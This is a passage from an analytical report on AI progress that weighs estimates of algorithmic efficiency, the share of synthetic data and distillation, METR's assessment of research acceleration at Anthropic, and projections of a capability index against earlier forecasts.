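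These estimates partly measure different things. Progress since 2023 includes reasoning models, which a study of pretraining up to 2023 leaves out. MIRI's figure also describes *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, since a follower can train on the leader's outputs. If a study counts only the follower's compute, the benefit of those outputs shows up as an efficiency gain.

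The data are also sparse. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over twelve months, that fivefold gain in efficiency becomes 5¹², or about 244 million times a year. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that his statistical model wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's guess, with post-training included, is that efficiency grows about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

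These rates put a loose limit on synthetic data's share. If software improves by a factor of s a year and training compute grows by a factor of c, software's share of progress is

ln s / (ln s + ln c).

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses estimates of about 3.6 for s and 4.5 for c, which put software's share of progress at 46%, with a range from 31% to 71%. Two other sets of estimates give 40% and 52%. Synthetic data is only one part of software, so on this accounting it explains less than about half of recent progress. That limit would be higher if compute has grown more slowly lately, as Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest.

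### Old ideas that pay more at larger scale

Some measured efficiency gains may not come from new ideas or new data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* using *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time and measure the loss of performance. Most changes to model design and training reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. At small scale, all the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual results.

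They then compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers began replacing in 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
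|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 |
| Correcting the balance of parameters and tokens, as *Chinchilla* recommended | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 |

The two largest changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer who made both changes once and then only bought more computers would appear to make algorithmic progress every year. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its yearly progress against them is zero.

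Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times for the period, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. If better data accounted for all of that factor, it would explain 19% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, so even a modest error in the slopes would change the unexplained factor a lot.

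### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's dataset, which is bigger, much closer to the tasks people test, and includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages.

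Millidge calls his argument "theoretically just vibes" and says it rests on his experience in the field. Comparing two released models can't prove it, because Qwen3 also used much more compute and different post-training. He therefore proposes training old and new designs on old and new datasets with equal compute.

Patel and Han ran almost exactly that experiment a year later, and their results with small models support him. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues seems to contradict him, but the two studies cover different periods and use different measures. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the largest gain in the reconstruction. They also measured benchmark scores, while the 22,000-fold estimate relies on loss. Training data chosen to resemble exam questions can raise a benchmark score considerably while doing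 little to improve the prediction of ordinary text.

The support for Millidge doesn't extend to synthetic data, though. Patel and Han's newest corpus, UltraFineWeb, consists of web pages that a classifier selected, and they say they did not test synthetic data. Their 12-fold gain shows how much careful selection from a larger crawl can help a small model, and some of the improvement that people credit to synthetic data may also come from such selection.

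Data selection may also matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs to use its limited capacity on the best text, while a large one can learn from mediocre text without much harm. They add that newer model designs saved compute and also kept very large training runs from breaking down. An experiment with small models doesn't measure that second benefit.

The choice of test matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a diverse 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText on the benchmarks, which were mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English. A coding test might well have reversed the order.

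Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes a substantial but smaller share of the progress to data. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the transformer itself and the *Chinchilla* correction, have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He counts better data, longer inputs, hardware-specific tuning and new kinds of training separately.

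As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. On a logarithmic scale, data would then account for 45% of the improvement that isn't due to hardware. The factors are guesses, chosen so that their product is 600, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Nanochat's better data is again selected web text.

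Commenters on his post also dispute the boundary between data and algorithms. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games it played against itself. Its training data was all synthetic, but a better algorithm produced that data. The same is true of reinforcement learning in language models, so gains from the kind of synthetic data that probably matters most could be credited to either data or algorithms.

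### Distillation and the four-month lag

Distillation is the clearest case of a large gain from synthetic data. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Excluding the teacher's training, this is an efficiency gain of more than thirty times. A developer without a teacher would have to train one first, and would use 103% of the teacher's compute in total to get a slightly worse model. Distillation therefore saves compute for developers who can use someone else's teacher or already have their own, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on R1's answers.

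Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason that the price of using a model of fixed quality falls by a factor of about 3 each year, for open models and after allowing for cheaper hardware. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so each new frontier model lets the next small model reach a level that used to require a larger one. If he is right, much of this yearly gain comes from transferring earlier frontier progress to cheaper models.

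The gap between open and closed models fits this account. Epoch AI estimates the gap at about four months in 2026, or roughly five index points at the usual pace. Some open developers disclose that they use stronger models as teachers, as the K2-Horizon team did with Kimi K3.

If the lag is steady, followers improve as fast as the leader. Suppose the lag would be twelve months without distillation instead of four. Distillation would then put followers eight months, or about ten index points, ahead of where they would otherwise be, and would contribute nothing to the leader's position. While the lag shrank from twelve months to four, followers would improve faster than the leader, so an average over all models would overestimate the pace of the frontier.

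The four-month lag doesn't measure how much distillation helps followers, because they also copy published methods, buy more chips and improve their own research. Anson Ho notes that distillation isn't the whole explanation for how Chinese developers keep up. The real lag may be longer, because closed developers hold back some of their best models.

### Synthetic data inside the leading laboratories

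Distillation from stronger models, one kind of synthetic data, can explain almost none of the progress at the frontier, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. But a leading developer can also improve a model by training it on its own verified attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Ho and Berg estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by roughly as much as they would have with 10 times more pretraining compute.

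Ho also points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Old ideas that help more at larger scale can't easily explain that improvement. He considers better data the more likely cause, and he counts reinforcement learning tasks and environments as data.

Synthetic data doesn't explain all of these gains either. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. Millidge describes companies paying doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. An expert's problem is of limited use unless the model attempts it and the attempt can be checked. The improvement comes from combining all three, which takes compute that doesn't appear in the dataset.

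A leading developer can also distil its own models, perhaps by training one that is too expensive to sell and using it to train a cheaper one. This improves the developer's best public model but not its best internal one. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

The controlled experiments on rewritten pretraining text allow a rough calculation. In one fit from Roberts and colleagues, a model trained only on educational web pages needs five times as many tokens to match a model trained on the best mixture with rewrites. The calculation assumes that a frontier developer got the same fivefold saving once during three years of software progress.

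| Yearly software progress | Total over three years | Share from a fivefold saving | Share from a 1.2-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 49% | 6% |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 23% | 3% |

The smaller saving is an invented figure for a developer whose human text is already varied and well selected. Rewrites helped much less when Roberts and colleagues used a stronger web corpus, so a frontier developer's saving is probably closer to the smaller figure. The shares cover only software progress and would be roughly half as large if training compute were included. They also exclude reinforcement learning, where synthetic data probably contributes much more to frontier progress.

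### The experiment that would settle the share

A frontier developer could measure synthetic data's contribution by training four models that differ only in who wrote the text.

| | Post-training on human-written answers | Post-training on model-written answers and attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining on human text** | Model A | Model B |
| **Pretraining with synthetic text added** | Model C | Model D |

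The difference between A and D is the total contribution of synthetic data. Comparing A with C, and B with D, shows whether synthetic pretraining text still helps after modern post-training, which the published experiments have not established. Averaging these two differences gives the Shapley value of synthetic pretraining text.

All four models should use the same total compute, including the compute for generating text and a fair share of the compute for training any teacher model. Otherwise distillation will appear to take almost no compute. Models A and B should use the compute they save to train for longer on the best human text available. If they trained on unfiltered web pages, the comparison would attribute the benefits of selecting better text to synthetic data. The web pages should also predate ChatGPT, to keep model-written text out of the human corpus.

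Tests should use the same harness and reasoning limit for every model, and the questions should be new. They should also cover obscure subjects, where synthetic data might do harm that an average score would hide.

Model A can't be trained with reinforcement learning, because it would be learning from its own attempts, which are synthetic data. It would therefore probably reason much worse than B, and the gap between them would reflect the combined effect of synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Separating the two effects would require a fifth model that is fine-tuned on verified model-written solutions but not itself trained with reinforcement learning.

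Four runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would be extremely expensive. A developer could instead train all four versions at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and see whether the differences grow or shrink with scale. The series would take about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the compute of one run at 10²⁶. Its largest models would use a thousand times as much compute as the largest public experiment on rewritten text, and the developer would have to extrapolate by only another factor of ten to reach the frontier.

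## Whether the pace is rising and how far it can be projected

Past gains support a forecast only if whatever caused them continues, which is the argument's fourth premise. The most direct evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But a doubling of the pace over a single year can come from one jump or a lasting change, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

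### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work its staff did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of that was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

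Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data Anthropic supplied: benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR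 says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The main public evidence on whether the pace is rising is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The overall judgement of METR's staff is that progress has been "around twice" as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

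The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR calls the recent ones Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate as 80%. If that figure is exact, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the 80% very uncertain and thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

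Staff estimates are much higher. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writes that Anthropic researchers put their productivity gain at a median of 2 times with Opus 4.6 in February, and at an average of 4 times with Mythos. By October, users of the best internal model put it at around 12 times. METR treats the October answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Todd points to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the gain staff put at 4 times was about 1.6 times.

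Even an accurate figure for productivity would overstate the effect on progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, a plausible relation invented here for illustration. A 1.6-fold gain in labour would then make progress about 1.26 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require a fourfold gain.

### One jump or a steeper slope

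Anthropic's own estimates had been moving towards METR's. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR could read. There the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

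The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi, and the Haiku 5.5 card estimated about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval, so these estimates don't conflict, but they don't independently confirm each other because they share most of their data.

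Judging by public models alone, progress could also have jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and otherwise kept its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses that jump. If Anthropic made eight months of progress in two, it gained six extra months, so an otherwise ordinary year with this jump would contain 18 months of progress. That is 1.5 times the old rate, which is the bottom of METR's interval.

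Fitting a straight line can make a jump look even larger. If releases are evenly spaced over the year and the jump falls in the middle, the fitted line rises 1.6 to 1.75 times as fast as the old trend, depending on whether it has to start from that trend. So most of the measured acceleration could come from a single jump that may not happen again.

The internal models are the best evidence against this reading, though Model 2 adds little. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, which he equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the abilities of Model 2, which Anthropic built for internal use, and notes a larger gain on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. The case for a rising pace rests mainly on Models 3 and 4, and two models are weak evidence of a trend.

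*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have occurred because Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new and larger tier of models, used more compute than the trend would predict. If so, later models would return to a slower pace, though perhaps not all the way to the old one. METR's finding on compute counts against this explanation, and METR had internal figures that the earlier analysis lacked.

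Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's scores had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, so part of Anthropic's acceleration may be the same change a year later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on a minor news blog, reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

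METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' real ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first explanation would make the acceleration smaller. For example, if Anthropic now gains 19 index points a year and its old rate was really 14, not the measured 10, the speed-up would be 1.4 times instead of 1.9.

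A rough check also favours the smaller figure for the field as a whole. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and training compute by a factor of 4.5. If the index rises with the logarithm of the two combined, and compute growth hasn't changed, progress at 1.9 times the old rate requires software efficiency to grow by a factor of about 44 a year. Progress at 1.4 times the old rate requires a factor of about 11, close to Anson Ho's guess of 10. A single company can exceed the field's rate for a while by adopting methods its rivals already use.

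In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam denied that the rate of progress had kept climbing and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures for its own agents rose considerably between March and October, although the agents still failed most of the tasks longer than two hours. In METR's November update on public models, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which is fast but no faster than the estimates from early 2026. Naam's doubt therefore still stands for public models, but it is weaker for Anthropic's internal models, whose scores he didn't have.

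### Gains that run out and gains that renew

Some causes of progress give only a one-time boost. Scaling up reinforcement learning is the most important candidate because developers started with very little of it. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute, and that share grows tenfold a year. After two years it would use the whole budget, and could then grow only as fast as the budget. If total compute grows 4.5 times a year, the growth in compute for reinforcement learning would fall from 45 times a year to 4.5 times.

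*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that measured progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of compute spending. That spending had a lot of room to grow at first, since post-training took only about 5% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1. Frontier developers don't publish the current share, so outsiders can't tell how much room remains.

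Adopting a new data source also gives a one-time gain, which carries over to later models but can't be repeated. If rewriting web pages lets a developer reach the same loss with a fifth of the compute, and software otherwise improves tenfold a year, the switch equals about eight months of software progress. A 1.2-fold saving, which is more realistic for a corpus that is already good, equals about one month. OpenAI's sharp fall in pretraining loss in 2026 may be another one-time gain, if it came from catching up on delayed training runs.

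Synthetic data can also bring repeated gains. Each better model solves some problems that its predecessor almost never solved, and developers can train the next model on those solutions, provided they have such problems and a way to verify the answers. Both are much easier to obtain in mathematics and programming than in management or historical research, so progress may continue in the first two fields after it has slowed in the others.

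Compute can keep growing for as long as developers can pay for it. Two more years of growth at 4.5 times a year would mean about 20 times as much compute. If compute stopped growing while software kept improving at the same rate, the pace of progress would fall by about half, based on Tadepalli's figures.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence that limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would block progress in the next 12 months. This is the best available support for the fourth premise, and it addresses the fear that data will run short. But METR isn't confident in the conclusion, its understanding of the limits changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

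### When faster research sustains itself

AI that speeds up AI research differs from the other renewing causes because each improvement in AI can speed up the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and a possible later stage in which Claude builds and trains its own successors. People still direct the work. METR's interviewees said the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

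Feedback can exist without growing stronger. A common model of research gives the growth rate of software efficiency as

g = k × R^λ / S^β,

where S is the efficiency already reached, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to

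S^(λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next come sooner, so growth speeds up without new hardware. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate, which would appear as a straight line on a capability index that rises with the logarithm of efficiency. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows even though AI does all the work.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, both invented values, then after a tenfold gain in efficiency software improves 1.6 times as fast as it did at the start. If β is 0.8 instead, it improves only 0.6 times as fast after the same gain.

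The condition is harder to meet if research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose that labour and this compute contribute equally to research effort on a logarithmic scale, and that the compute is fixed. Doubling AI labour then multiplies R by only 1.4, and λ/2 must exceed β. In the first example, λ/2 is 0.3 and β is 0.4, so the feedback fades. More efficient software also reduces the compute that some experiments need, which would put the real threshold between these two cases.

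Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits progress between software and compute, with software accounting for a little under half. This kind of feedback acts only on software, so to double the overall pace while compute grows as before, AI would have to make software progress about 3.2 times as fast. Given the uncertainty in the split, the required speed-up could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.2 times.

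METR's result doesn't show whether Anthropic meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A company can double its pace by giving its staff better AI tools and then stay at the new pace. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace keeps rising after accounting for compute growth, and one year of data that includes a large jump can't establish that.

### Five projections from one starting point

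The best public models scored about 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026. A reasonable current pace for the whole frontier is about 20 points a year, which is Epoch's 14 multiplied by METR's 1.4 for all developers. The projections below all start from this score and pace and differ only in the pace they assume afterwards.

| Assumption | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years | Index, November 2028 |
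|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gains run out after six months; pace falls to 6 points a year | 10 | 13 | 19 | 193 |
| Only the recent increase runs out; pace returns to 14 | 10 | 17 | 31 | 205 |
| All causes renew; pace stays at 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 214 |
| Pace rises by 40% a year | 11 | 24 | 57 | 231 |
| Pace doubles every year | 12 | 29 | 87 | 261 |

The first row uses Epoch's rate of 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The last row extends the doubling that METR found at Anthropic to every year and the whole frontier, which is a much stronger claim than METR makes.

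After two years, the highest and lowest projections differ by 68 points, more than the rise of about 48 points since GPT-4. After six months, they differ by only two points, much less than the confidence interval for a typical frontier model, which is about ten points wide. Scores from the first half of 2027 will therefore hardly show whether the pace is about to fall or double. By the end of that year, the extremes would be clearly distinct, but the three middle rows would still be hard to tell apart.

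Extrapolating time horizons has the same problem on a larger scale. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would grow to about 4,100 hours after two years, roughly two years of one person's work. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would reach about 430 hours, or less than three months of work.

### Forecasters and their record

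AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects rapid progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time for METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of one working week would grow to about 1,600 to 2,600 hours in two years. Their view doesn't depend on Anthropic staff's claims about their own productivity. Todd reports that the group's estimate of the gain was close to Greenblatt's 1.6. Todd has also extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

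The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In its survey of April and May 2026, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events).

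Much of the gap between the panel and AI Futures comes from the panel's definition of general intelligence, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate most research at Anthropic and still fail that test in negotiation or nursing management. But the definition doesn't explain the whole gap, because the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

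In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His forecast is compatible with fast progress throughout 2026, so the evidence so far does not refute it. Progress would slow as he expects if reinforcement learning has provided a one-off gain of the kind described above.

Several earlier projections have already met their results.

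| Projection | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling time: horizon of about 7 hours by July 2026 | At least 16 hours by spring | Too slow |
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve: ceiling of about 4 hours | About 12 hours in February 2026 | Too slow |
| Epoch's trend: index of 165 when GPT-6 Astra came out | 167 | Small |
| Epoch in 2022: high-quality text runs out before 2026 | Epoch moved the date to between 2026 and 2032 | Too pessimistic |
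| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | 1.9 times at Anthropic by METR's estimate, of which AI is perhaps 80% | Probably too slow |

Zvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. He also puts the doubling METR found several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had considered extreme. Recent forecasts of a slowdown have done badly, and forecasters who still expect one should explain what will be different this time.

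However, the table is not a fair sample of forecasts, because predictions about the next point on a trend can be checked quickly, while predictions of full automation are mostly for 2027 or later and can't have failed yet. Projecting from the fastest recent stretch would already have been wrong once. Anthropic's gain with Mythos Preview was at least four times its old pace, but the next model, Model 2, did not repeat it.

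Epoch's forecast was the most accurate in the table and the least ambitious, extending a straight line by about three months. METR's seven-month doubling time described the previous six years well but was off by more than a factor of two within about a year of its publication. Both the fit to past data and the length of the forecast matter. No published method has yet predicted frontier capability accurately two years ahead through a change of training method like the arrival of reasoning models.
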